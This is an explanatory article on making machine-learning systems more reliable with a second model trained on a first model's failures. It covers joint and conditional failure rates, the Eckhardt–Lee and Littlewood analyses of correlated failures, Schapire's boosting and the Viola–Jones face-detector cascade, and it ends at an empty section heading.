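# Training a Second Model to Succeed Where a First Model Fails

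## What a second model is meant to add

Training a second model to succeed where a first model fails is a way to make a machine-learning system more reliable. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer, and in practice these models get some inputs wrong. Engineers can try to reduce the errors by improving the model, or they can leave it unchanged, collect the inputs on which it fails, and train another model to handle those. The existing model is the first model, or A, and the added one is the second model, or B.

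The idea is much older than machine learning. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) names Charles Babbage as probably the first person to advocate using two computers, which at the time were people who did calculations. Software engineers adopted the idea around the early 1980s. Separate teams write versions of the same program, every version runs on each input, and another mechanism determines the final output. Airbus aircraft use software built this way. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps guard against mistakes in the requirements.

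A second model is attractive mainly because two models could fail together far less often than either fails alone. If A and B each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail together on one input in a million. Some uses require very low failure rates. Under aviation rules, catastrophic failures of an airliner's flight controls should never occur in the life of an aircraft type, which engineers usually translate as a probability of one in a billion per hour. Targets for AI are less strict but still demanding. In *New Paper*, a 2026 post on the reliability of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), Princeton researchers call for 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before an agent works alone where the stakes are high.

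### Failures and failure rates

A *failure* is an unacceptable output on a particular input. For example, a model that reads handwritten postcodes in a sorting office might read a 7 as a 1, sending the letter to the wrong town. Somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as unacceptable, and the standard can be strict. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had language models read official web pages about chemicals and list the hazard codes. They counted a list as a failure if it differed at all from the official record, even by one missing code.

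The *test distribution* is the source from which testers draw inputs at random. For the postcode reader, it might be all letters that pass through one sorting office in a year. The *failure rate* is the probability that a model fails on an input drawn from that source. If A misreads 2 letters in every 100 over a very long run of random draws, its failure rate is 2%. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses the same long-run definition.

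A failure rate means very little without a test distribution. The same reader, with no change to the model, might fail on 6% of letters at an office that handles more foreign mail. A physicist turned AI safety researcher, commenting on the forum post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, gives the starker example of a car that could be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and 10% reliable, or not reliable at all, in cold rain.

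With two models, testers need two more quantities. The *joint failure rate* is the probability that both models fail on the same input. For example, A and B might both misread a smudged envelope, though not necessarily in the same way. The *conditional failure rate* is the probability that B fails on an input, given that A failed on it. To estimate it, a tester runs B on only the letters that A misread and calculates the fraction that B also misreads.

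Failures are *independent* when the joint failure rate equals the product of the two separate failure rates. Suppose A misreads a letter only when its camera flickers, B has its own camera, and each camera flickers at random. Then B is just as likely to misread a letter that A misread as any other letter, so the failures are independent.

One identity connects these quantities:

**joint failure rate = first model's failure rate × conditional failure rate**

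The share of inputs on which models A and B both fail is the share on which A fails, times the fraction of those on which B fails too. This holds for any two models, provided A fails at least sometimes, because it is only a way of counting. Multiplying A's failure rate by B's *overall* failure rate gives the right answer only when the failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, warn engineers against doing this. If two channels each fail on one demand in a thousand, engineers cannot claim on that basis alone that the pair fails on one in a million, because the channels' failures tend to coincide.

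### Ten thousand test inputs

Suppose testers run A and B on the same 10,000 inputs, drawn at random from the test distribution. A fails on 200, B fails on 300, and both fail on 90.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 9,590 | 210 | 9,800 |
| **A fails** | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| **Total** | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

A's failure rate is 2% and B's is 3%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.06% of cases, or 6 in this test. The testers counted 90. B failed on 45% of the 200 cases that A failed, so the joint failure rate is 2% × 45% = 0.9%, fifteen times what multiplying the separate rates gives.

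B fails on 3% of inputs overall, but on 45% of the inputs that A fails on and about 2.1% of those that A handles correctly. The overall failure rates, 2% for A and 3% for B, don't show this overlap. They are compatible with any joint failure rate from zero to 2%, because B's 300 failures might include none of A's 200 or all of them. Measuring the joint rate requires running both models on the same inputs and counting how often both fail.

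B is still useful here. It succeeds on 110 of A's 200 failures, a *complementary rate* of 55%, so a system that always used the right model would fail on 90 inputs instead of 200. If the two models failed independently, we would expect it to fail on only 6.

A different B, a specialist, might fail on 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs but on only 10 of A's 200 failures. Its overall failure rate is 10%, which makes it a much worse model by the usual measure. But its conditional failure rate is only 5%, and the joint failure rate drops to 0.1%, half of what independence would predict. Littlewood and colleagues call this negative dependence, meaning that one version is especially unlikely to fail in situations where the other is especially likely to. Training B on A's failures is an attempt to produce negative dependence deliberately.

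### Three questions

People who propose a second model often treat three separate questions as one. Can anyone train a model that succeeds where the first model fails? Can the system determine from a live input whether to use that model? And can anyone show that the resulting failure rate is as low as hoped?

The table shows how well training worked for one imaginary B, which succeeds on 110 of the 200 inputs where A fails. The testers know which 110 because they have the correct answers, but a running system does not. If each input has one right answer, the two models disagree on at least 320 inputs, and A is right on 210 of those. Always using B's answer produces 300 failures, which is worse than using A alone. Reducing failures from 200 to 90 requires a rule that can distinguish the 110 inputs where only B is right from the 210 where only A is right. No rule that picks one of the two answers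 can succeed on more than 99.1% of inputs, the share on which at least one model is right.

Some systems don't have to choose between two conflicting answers. Littlewood and Rushby describe the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. It has a primary system that runs about 100,000 lines of software and a far simpler secondary system of hard-wired circuits. Either one can shut down the reactor. Nobody has to work out which one was right, because shutting down is safe, but this arrangement makes needless shutdowns more likely. A postcode reader has no equivalent safe action, except passing the letter to a human clerk.

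The step that chooses between the models' answers can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues account for this when they calculate the reliability of a vote among three models. Adding models cannot reduce the system's failure probability below the voter's own. Suppose the choosing step fails on 1% of inputs, whatever the models do, and otherwise finds the right answer whenever either model has it. With the numbers in the table, the system then fails on about 1.9% of inputs (1% plus 99% of 0.9%), compared with 2% for A alone.

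Demonstrating a low failure rate takes many tests, even for an excellent system. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a failure rate is no worse than one in a thousand requires about 4,600 test inputs without a failure. The number of tests grows in proportion, so one in a million requires about 4.6 million. I suspect this is much of why people are tempted to multiply two models' failure rates, since two runs of 4,600 tests then seem to replace one run of 4.6 million.

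 Multiplication is only as good as the independence behind it, so the saving is illusory unless someone has evidence for that as well.

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) wrote in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method then existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Read literally, that is too strong, since anyone can draw inputs at random and count failures. The difficulty is presumably getting a figure that would still hold in a working plant. The regulators expect redundancy and diversity to remain useful for AI.

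### Wear and design faults

Redundancy works well in hardware because parts tend to wear out separately. The seal in one hydraulic pump may crack years before the seal in its twin, so the chance of losing both pumps on one flight is small. Aircraft designers rely on this, and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists backup systems such as extra engines and hydraulics among the standard techniques of safe design in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The FAA defines redundancy as having more than one independent way of doing the job, and it counts a set of failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent.

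A design fault does not behave like wear. It is a mistake in the plan, and every copy built to the plan contains it.

The classic case is the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket carted two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other served as a backup. According to extracts from the official report hosted by Universität Bielefeld, the backup stopped working 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence, when a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in the software. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit stopped for the same reason. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

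The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), found that both inertial reference units were physically healthy when they switched themselves off. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and engineers had left one number conversion unprotected because they believed the value could never grow too large. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup can take over. The Board traced the decision to a habit of planning only for faults of that kind.

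If conventional software fails on an input, it will fail again every time the exact circumstances recur. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a program with no randomness in it can still have a meaningful failure rate, because chance determines which inputs it receives. A second copy of such a program, given the same inputs, fails whenever the first does, so its conditional failure rate is 100%. If B in the table were a copy of A, it would fail in all 200 cases where A fails.

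A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so it can fail on an input once and succeed on it the next time. Even so, it can fail repeatedly on particular inputs. Tunctürk and colleagues tested three models on nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed every attempt on three chemicals and none on the other six. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed seven times, all on one chemical. Both models ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness, which accounts for some of the repetition, but retrying either one would have been a poor backup.

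Components that share a model tend to fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that they did so far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and therefore advises against multiplying their reliabilities. Substituting a different model significantly weakened the association between failures in all six comparisons.

A second model with its own training need not inherit every fault of the first, but it may still share many of them, because some inputs are harder than others for almost any model. Proposals to have one AI check another face the same difficulty, and so do plans to stack several safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that if all the stacked techniques share a weakness, the same failure can get past every one of them.

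## Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

If some inputs are harder than others, that is enough to make multiplying two failure rates give the wrong rate of joint failure. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) calculated the size of this error. They were considering programmers who separately write versions of the same flight software, but the argument applies to any process that produces fallible products, including a training run.

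### Hard inputs

The analysis starts with a training process rather than a single model. The process is everything the engineers fix in advance, such as the data and the training method. Chance settles the rest, including the starting values of the model's parameters, so a thousand runs would give a thousand slightly different postcode readers. The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the fraction of readers that misread a particular letter, x, over a very long series of runs. A typed postcode might have a difficulty of 0.001 and a smudged one 0.5.

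The derivation has three steps.

1. Pick a letter x at random and one reader from the process. The reader fails with probability θ(x). Averaged over all letters in the test distribution, this gives E[θ], the average failure rate of readers from this process. Call it p.
2. Keep the same letter and run the process again, separately, to get a second reader. Nothing passes between the two runs, so on this letter the readers fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x).
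3. Average that over all letters. The result is E[θ²], the average of the squared difficulty.

The average of a set of squares is larger than the square of the average unless all the numbers are equal, and the difference is the variance:

**joint failure rate = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)**

Multiplying the two failure rates gives p², which leaves out the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance can't be negative, so multiplication never overstates the average joint failure rate, and it is exact only if every input is equally hard.

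Suppose 99% of letters are easy, with a difficulty of 0.001, and 1% are hard, with a difficulty of 0.5.

| | Share of letters | One reader fails | Both readers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| **Hard** | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| **All letters** | 100% | 0.599% | 0.250% |

Each reader misreads about 0.6% of letters. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.0036%, but the share of letters that both misread is actually 0.25%, about 70 times as high. B's failure rate rises from 0.6% overall to about 42% on the letters that A misreads, because A's failure is evidence that a letter is hard. Only 1% of all letters are hard, but 83% of the letters that A misreads are hard, and B misreads half of those.

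Almost all of the joint failure rate comes from the hard letters. If engineers eliminated every failure on easy letters, each reader's failure rate would drop from 0.6% to 0.5%, the joint rate would barely move, and the conditional failure rate would rise to 50%. The joint rate also depends on the mix of letters, and would double if hard letters went from 1% of the post to 2%.

Eckhardt and Lee anticipated the objection that there is no reason for separately made things to fail together, and answered it with an example about coins. Two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 given by multiplying. Neither coin affects the other, and the difference arises only because they are tossed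 under the same condition.

The problem remains even when failure rates are low, because it depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical population of programs that fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. About 99% of the inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest input causes only a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five of these programs would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. With this modest variation in difficulty, achieving that rate takes seventeen programs.

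All of this concerns averages over pairs. Two particular readers may misread completely different letters, even when the errors of pairs from the same process usually overlap. Engineers can use the formula to estimate how often a pair will fail together before they test it, but a count of that pair's joint failures is better evidence once it is available.

### What separate development leaves in common

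Littlewood and colleagues point out that early builders of multi-version software used "independent" in two senses. The teams worked without talking to each other, and the programs were then supposed to fail independently. The derivation shows that independent work does not guarantee independent failures. Step 2 already assumes perfect isolation between the teams, and the failures still coincide, so more isolation cannot fix the problem.

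Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, illustrates the problem with a pair of emergency cooling pumps. If one fails to start, an engineer should think the other more likely to fail, because the conditions are probably harsh for any pump of that type. In flight software, the difficulty of the programming problem has the same effect. Landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in good weather, so two teams are both more likely to get it wrong, even if they have never met.

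But an input's difficulty is the probability that whatever a given process produces will fail on it, so an input that is hard for one process can be easy for another, or for a person. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) looked at photographs of faces whose expressions all three models in a comparison had got wrong. The researchers had no trouble labelling these photographs.

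A second model may have different weaknesses from the first, but choosing one from a different company doesn't guarantee this. Models from different frontier labs choose the same wrong answers more often than their separate error patterns would predict, according to research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Programs written by language models also tend to fail on the same inputs, and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that the correlation stays strong when one model writes several versions.

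### Two different processes

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two processes differ. A and B now have their own difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B, and their own average failure rates, p_A and p_B. On a given letter, both fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over letters gives

**joint failure rate = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)**

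The covariance is positive if letters that are harder than usual for A's process tend to be harder than usual for B's. If the two processes are identical, it equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. But a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two deliberately different processes could in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Two readers can fail together far more often than the product of their failure rates, even when their training processes have mostly different weaknesses. Suppose half of the hard 1% of letters are smudged and half are foreign. A's process fails on 90% of the smudged letters and 10% of the foreign ones, and B's does the reverse. Both still fail on 0.1% of easy letters, so each fails on about 0.6% of letters overall. If one reader comes from each process, both fail on 0.09% of letters, compared with 0.41% if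 both come from A's process. That is a large improvement, but 0.09% is still 25 times the product of the two failure rates.

The covariance is positive here even though the two processes have opposite weaknesses. B is much better than A at smudged letters, but it still fails on 10% of them, compared with 0.1% of easy letters. If the overall failure rates stayed fixed, the covariance would be negative only if each process failed on fewer than about 0.35% of the letters that the other finds hard, so B would have to be almost as good at smudged letters as at easy ones.

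A second model can beat independence simply by doing badly on easy inputs. The specialist described earlier did so mostly by failing so often where A succeeds, so beating independence is not a goal in itself.

Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2001 that nobody could at that time justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had calculated the covariance for programs from two experiments and found it positive in one and negative in the other, but the negative case was rather contrived. The calculation also needed dozens of programs, so an engineer with only one A and one B could not do it.

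Using different processes is still a good choice when they are equally good. Littlewood and Miller proved that if two versions from process A have the same expected joint failure rate as two from process B, then one version from each has an expected joint failure rate at least as low. Without this condition, process B can be very different from process A but so much less reliable that a second model from process A would be the better partner.

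### When A's failures shape B

Both formulas assume that the two developments do not affect each other. Training B on A's failures breaks that assumption on purpose. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the theory to developments with shared influences, meaning anything uncertain that affects both versions, such as a correction to the specification or a change of deadline. A shared influence can link the two failures even on a single fixed input, which adds another term:

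**joint failure rate = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + average covariance within an input**

The last term measures how A's and B's errors on the same letter vary together across many imagined repeats of the whole project. If deadlines vary between repeats, and a short deadline makes both readers more likely to misread a letter, the covariance for that letter is positive. If the shared influence is instead a list of A's failures used to train B, the covariance should be negative, because in the repeats where A happens to misread this kind of letter, B gets extra practice on it and is less likely to misread it. The covariance could still be positive if B begins as a copy of A or learns from A's answers, since B may then pick up whichever mistakes A happened to make.

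Go back to the simple example, where A misreads half of the hard letters. Suppose training on A's failures produces a B that misreads only 20% of the hard letters that A misreads. It still misreads half of the hard letters that A gets right, and it is no better than before on easy letters. The joint failure rate falls from 0.25% to 0.10%, made up as follows:

| Part of the joint failure rate | Size |
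|---|---|
| Product of the two failure rates | 0.003% |
| Covariance across inputs | 0.172% |
| Average covariance within an input | −0.075% |
| **Total** | **0.100%** |

After training, B succeeds on 83% of A's failures, and the covariance within inputs is negative, as intended. But the joint failure rate is still 37 times the product of the two models' failure rates, because the hard letters remain harder for B than the easy ones. A second model can therefore cut failures several times over even when its failures are far from independent of the first model's.

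Salako and Strigini found no general rule for whether one team's influence on another helps. The effect depends on how much the communication improves each version and how much it spreads the same mistakes. They did prove narrower results. For example, when two otherwise identical processes share a random influence, such as one randomly chosen set of test cases, giving each process its own random set never makes the expected joint failure rate worse. This result assumes that everything else stays the same, so it does not cover splitting a fixed set of training examples between A and B, which leaves each model with less data to learn from.

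Sharing can also help. Correcting an error in a common specification may make both versions reliable enough to fail together less often, even if their remaining failures are more alike. Correcting wrong labels in training data that A and B share could have the same effect. Salako and Strigini also suggest adjusting one version's development in response to the other's, for example by requiring one team to use a different algorithm from the one the other team chose. Training B on A's failures applies the same idea, but the adjustment responds to A's mistakes instead of a team's choice.

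### Inputs that no model gets right

Some inputs would cause any obtainable model to fail. For example, a sender may have written the wrong postcode, with nothing else on the envelope to reveal the mistake. Or half of all readers may read a handwritten digit as a 4 and the rest as a 9, while the official answer follows a convention that no model has learned. If c is the share of such inputs, the joint failure rate cannot be lower than c, whatever the training method and however many models the engineers add.

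Littlewood describes the extreme case, in which every component fails in 10% of operating conditions and none fails in the other 90%. Each component then fails 10% of the time, and any two fail together 10% of the time, although multiplying their failure rates would predict 1%.

A small c can matter a lot when the target failure rate is low. Suppose A and B each fail on one input in a thousand, and the target for their joint failure rate is one in a million. They can reach it only if at most one input in a million is impossible for both. If one in ten thousand is impossible for both, the joint rate is at least a hundred times the target, and B fails on at least 10% of the inputs that A fails on.

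That percentage goes up as A improves, because better training can remove other failures but not the ones on impossible inputs. If c is one in ten thousand and A fails on two inputs in ten thousand, B has no chance of succeeding on at least half of A's failures. A high conditional failure rate therefore doesn't always mean that B was badly trained.

Wrong labels in the test data need separate treatment. If someone recorded a clear 7 as a 1, two good readers will both answer 7 and both count as failures, even though they read the digit correctly. This puts a floor under the *measured* joint failure rate, which checking the labels by hand can lower. Wrong labels in the training data can cause real joint failures, because A and B may both learn the mistake and repeat it on new letters.

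When information is missing, as when rain has completely washed out a digit, a reader that guesses will sometimes be right. Two readers with different guesses have two chances, so their joint failure rate on such letters can be below 100%. But nothing in the letter shows which guess is right, so the second guess lowers the joint failure rate without giving the system a reliable way to deliver more letters.

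### Adding more models

If a second model helps only so much, a natural response is to add a third, and then a tenth. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, studied what happens with language models. They put true-or-false medical questions to 12 of them and described the errors with a *Gaussian copula*, a statistical method that links several events through hidden, normally distributed numbers. In the simplest version, every model has a hidden score on each question:

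**score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × the model's own noise**

U is a random number that all the models share on that question, and each model's noise is separate. A model gets the question wrong when its score falls below a threshold, which the researchers set to match that model's error rate. The correlation ρ determines how much U affects the score. At ρ = 0 the models err independently, and at ρ = 1 equally accurate models always err together. U corresponds to difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Once U is fixed, the models err independently, just as two readers do on a fixed letter.

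On the medical questions, ρ averaged 0.55 across pairs of models. If two models are each 80% accurate and have this correlation, both are wrong on about 9% of questions, compared with 4% under independence. Models from the same family had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, and models from different families about 0.4 to 0.5. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, ρ averaged 0.90.

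Turkmen and colleagues then asked how well anyone could do with an unlimited supply of models that all have the same error rate, ε, and the same correlation. Even the best possible rule for combining their answers has an error rate of

**Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)**

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With ε at 20% and ρ at 0.55, this comes to about 13%. An infinite number of models removes only about a third of the errors.

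With thousands of models, the combining rule has a very precise count of how many answered "true", and it can do no better than follow the majority. On some questions, the 13%, U is so unfavourable that most of the models are wrong. Adding more models makes the count more precise, but the majority on those questions is still wrong.

This limit is different from c. In the copula model, every model has at least some chance of answering each question correctly, so the probability that *all* of them are wrong keeps falling as the group grows. A large group nearly always produces at least one right answer, but the votes don't show which one it is. Similarly, in the postcode example, two readers both fail on only 0.25% of letters, but a system that fails whenever most of its readers fail would fail on at least 0.5%, whether it had three readers or three thousand, compared with 0.6% for one reader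 alone.

The measured gains were small too. GPT-5-chat, the most accurate single model on the medical questions, was wrong about 17% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the best group of five models. Larger groups did worse, partly because the researchers had too few questions to learn how to interpret every combination of answers.

The copula closely matched the number of models that were wrong on each question, but extending it to very reliable models would be risky. These models were wrong on about 17% to 34% of questions. If ρ stays fixed below 1, the copula implies that the conditional failure rate falls towards zero as models improve, whereas if a fixed share of inputs is impossible, the rate rises towards 100%. Data from models that are wrong this often cannot show which effect will dominate at one failure in a thousand.

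### When multiplication is allowed

There is one arrangement in which a product does give a valid upper limit. Littlewood and Rushby pair a complex channel A, which everyone accepts will sometimes fail, with a channel B so simple that it may be *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail in the relevant way on any input. Either channel can put the system into a safe state, as at Sizewell B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random input, and let q be the probability that B is not perfect. Then

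**system failure probability ≤ p_A × q**

The system is safe if either A succeeds or B is perfect, so it can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. For their proof, Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect depends on its design and doesn't change from input to input. If p_A and q are known, A's failure on a particular input therefore gives no information about whether B is perfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

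The failure rates of two ordinary channels, A and B, cannot simply be multiplied, because whether each one fails depends on how hard the input is. Learning that A fails on an input therefore changes the probability that B fails on it. Replacing B's failure rate with the probability that B has any fault at all removes this shared dependence, since whether B has a fault does not depend on the input.

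If A fails on one input in a thousand and assessors put a 1% probability on B being imperfect, the limit on the probability that both fail is one in a hundred thousand. This figure combines a failure rate with a degree of confidence, so it isn't the failure rate anyone would observe in this system over the long run. The system never fails for the reasons under consideration if B is perfect, but it could fail as often as A does, once in a thousand inputs, if B is imperfect. The combined figure is reasonable for deciding whether to switch a plant on, but it is easy to misread.

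Assessors don't know p_A and q exactly, and a single doubt can raise both estimates. If A fails in testing because somebody misunderstood the safety requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assign a probability C to faults common to both channels and assume that any such fault makes the system fail. The limit becomes roughly C + p_A × q. They suggest one in a hundred thousand as a cautious value for C, following the limits that British assessors place on such claims. In the example, that doubles the total to two in a hundred thousand. Improving B could reduce the total towards C but not below it.

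Showing that q is small is hard. The evidence Littlewood and Rushby have in mind is a very simple design, a formal specification that captures what safety requires, a mathematical proof that the software meets it, and tests with no failures. One test failure invalidates the claim, and the whole channel then has to be replaced.

A learned model can rarely be proved correct. Engineers train a model to recognize a handwritten 7 because nobody can write a complete specification of what one looks like, and without a specification there is nothing to prove the model against. Testers also usually find a failure quickly, and after that q equals 1 and the limit is A's own failure rate. A second model trained on A's failures is especially unlikely to be perfect, because it has to handle the hardest inputs.

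A simple rule has a better chance. A few lines of code could check each postcode against the official list and send any letter with a nonexistent code to a clerk. Engineers might well prove that this check never lets such a code through. But the proof would cover only that kind of mistake. If the reader mistook one real postcode for another, the wrong code would pass the check every time.

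## Training the second model on the first model's failures

A learned second model will almost never be perfect, but it can still help a great deal if it is good at the inputs that A gets wrong. The obvious way to get one is to collect A's failures and train B on them. *Boosting*, the theory behind this, grew out of a question that Kearns and Valiant left open in the late 1980s. They asked whether a training method that only produces models slightly better than guessing can be used to build a combined model that is almost always right. Kearns argued that running the method many times and taking a majority vote would not be enough. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) showed that it can be done by letting the mistakes of the earlier models determine which inputs the next one trains on.

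### Three models and a vote

Schapire's construction is for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a handwritten digit is a 7.

1. Train A on inputs drawn from the test distribution.
2. Train B on a mixture. For each training example, toss a coin. On heads, draw inputs until A gets one right, and on tails, draw until A gets one wrong. A is therefore right on half of the mixture.
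3. Train a third model on inputs where A and B disagree.
4. On a live input, take the majority answer. If A and B agree, their answer stands, and otherwise the third model's answer settles it.

Suppose each model fails on at most a share α of new inputs drawn in the same way as its training examples. Then the failure rate of the vote, on the test distribution, is at most

**3α² − 2α³**

If α is 10%, the vote fails on at most 2.8% of inputs.

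Out of 10,000 inputs, A fails on 1,000. B fails on 10% of its half-and-half mixture, but its mistakes could be in either half or both.

| | Mistakes spread evenly | All on A's failures | All on A's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B's failure rate where A failed** | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| **B's failure rate where A succeeded** | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| **Both fail** | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| **A and B disagree** | 1,800 | 800 | 2,800 |
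| **Third model wrong (10% of disagreements)** | 180 | 80 | 280 |
| **Failures of the vote** | 280 | 280 | 280 |

The system fails on 2.8% of inputs in every column. If B does worse on A's failures, both models are wrong on more inputs, and the vote cannot correct those. If B does better on them, it makes more mistakes elsewhere, so the third model has more disagreements to get wrong. In the last column, B succeeds on all of A's failures, so the joint failure rate is zero, and every system failure comes from the third model picking the wrong answer.

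The same formula gives the failure rate of a majority vote among three models that fail independently, each on a share α of inputs. Boosting reaches the same rate without assuming independence, but it assumes that B fails on only 10% of a mixture in which half the inputs are ones that A got wrong. That is much harder to achieve than a 10% failure rate on ordinary inputs.

### Why half and half

Half of B's training is on inputs that A already handles, to keep B from just learning to reverse A's answers. In a yes/no task, the right answer to every one of A's failures is the opposite of A's answer. If B trained only on those failures, it could get a perfect training score by working out what A would answer and reversing it. On ordinary inputs, that model would be wrong wherever A is right, which is 90% of the time in the example.

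Schapire added the successes to "destroy this advantage" that A has. On the half-and-half mixture, B would be right half the time whether it copied A's answers or reversed them. Any B that beats 50% must have learned something about the digits that it could not get from A's answers.

The shortcut is weaker, but still present, when there are many possible answers, because knowing that A is wrong rules out only one of them. If A often misreads a 7 as a 1, its failures include many 7s that look like 1s and very few real 1s. A second postcode reader trained only on those failures could learn to read every 1 as a 7.

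### What the guarantee assumes

Schapire assumes that the training method beats guessing on *every* distribution of inputs, including any mixture the construction produces. If that holds, the construction can be applied to its own results. Nine models, in three groups of three, would fail on 0.23% of inputs, and 27 models would fail on about 16 in a million.

In real tasks, the assumption usually fails before then. Suppose 30% of A's failures are on letters that no obtainable model can read. B then fails on at least 15% of its mixture, however long it trains, so it cannot reach the 10% failure rate needed for the guarantee. These unreadable letters make up 3% of all letters, so the vote fails on at least 3% of them all.

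Schapire also stated the result in reverse. If a method can't reach 99.9% accuracy on some task, there must be some distribution of inputs on which it can't do even slightly better than guessing. Engineers who keep training new models on the inputs that earlier models got wrong should expect to arrive at something like that distribution.

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, replaces the coin tosses with weights. Every training example starts with the same weight. After each round, the method calculates the model's weighted error, ε, and multiplies the weight of every example the model got right by ε/(1 − ε). If A was wrong on 10% of the examples, the weights of the other 90% shrink to a ninth. A's failures and successes then carry equal total weight, as in Schapire's half-and-half mixture. The next model trains on the new weights, and the process repeats. At the end, all the models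 vote, each with weight log((1 − ε)/ε), so a model with a weighted error of 10% outvotes five with weighted errors of 40%.

The later models do get worse. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) used AdaBoost to build a face detector from simple rules, such as whether the eye region is darker than the cheeks below it. In a longer account of the system, Viola and Jones report that the rules picked in early rounds were wrong on 10% to 30% of the weighted examples, while those picked in later rounds were wrong on 40% to 50% and so added very little.

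### A chain of face detectors

A face detector has to examine windows of a picture at every position and size, and nearly all of them contain no face. The pictures in Viola and Jones's test set had up to about 580,000 windows each. Their first boosted detector, which used 200 rules, found 95% of faces and raised a false alarm on one window in 14,084. At that rate, a picture with 580,000 windows would produce about 40 false alarms. Viola and Jones wanted a rate closer to one in a million.

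Their solution was a *cascade*, a chain of detectors in which a window counts as a face only if every stage accepts it. The first stage trains on faces and randomly chosen non-faces. The engineers then run it over pictures that contain no faces, so everything it detects is a false alarm, and train the second stage on the same faces plus those false alarms. The third stage trains on whatever gets past the first two. Each stage sets its threshold low enough to accept nearly all faces, even if it lets through many non-faces.

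Viola and Jones give an example with ten stages. If each stage accepts 30% of the non-faces that reach it and 99% of the faces, the whole cascade accepts

**0.3¹⁰ ≈ 6 in a million non-faces, and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of faces**

Multiplying these rates is sound because each one is conditional. The 30% for the fifth stage is its false-alarm rate on windows that the first four stages have already wrongly accepted. The calculation applies the identity for the joint failure rate nine times and, unlike the multiplication that Littlewood and Rushby warn against, does not assume independence.

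The only difficulty is achieving 30% at each stage. The windows that reach the later stages look most like faces, so those stages need more rules to reject them. In the finished detector, the first stage used two rules, the second ten, the next two 25 each and the three after that 50 each. The detector had 38 stages and 6,060 rules in all. It is still fast because the early stages reject most windows, so the average window needs only eight rules.

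A cascade reduces false alarms but misses more faces. Later stages never see a face that an earlier stage has rejected, so ten stages that each miss 1% of faces together miss nearly 10%. On a test set of 130 pictures containing 507 faces, the finished detector found 91.4% of the faces with 50 false alarms, a false-alarm rate below 3 in a million windows. When Viola and Jones tightened it to allow only ten false alarms, it found 76.1%. This trade-off is good if false alarms are the main problem. It would suit a postcode reader only if the office could send every rejected letter to a clerk.

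The cascade also had an unusually good supply of failures. The 9,500 face-free pictures contained about 350 million windows, and nobody had to label them individually. Viola and Jones collected up to 6,000 false alarms for each stage. But once the earlier stages let through fewer than about 17 windows in a million, the pictures no longer provide 6,000 false alarms.

### Language models that correct or complement each other

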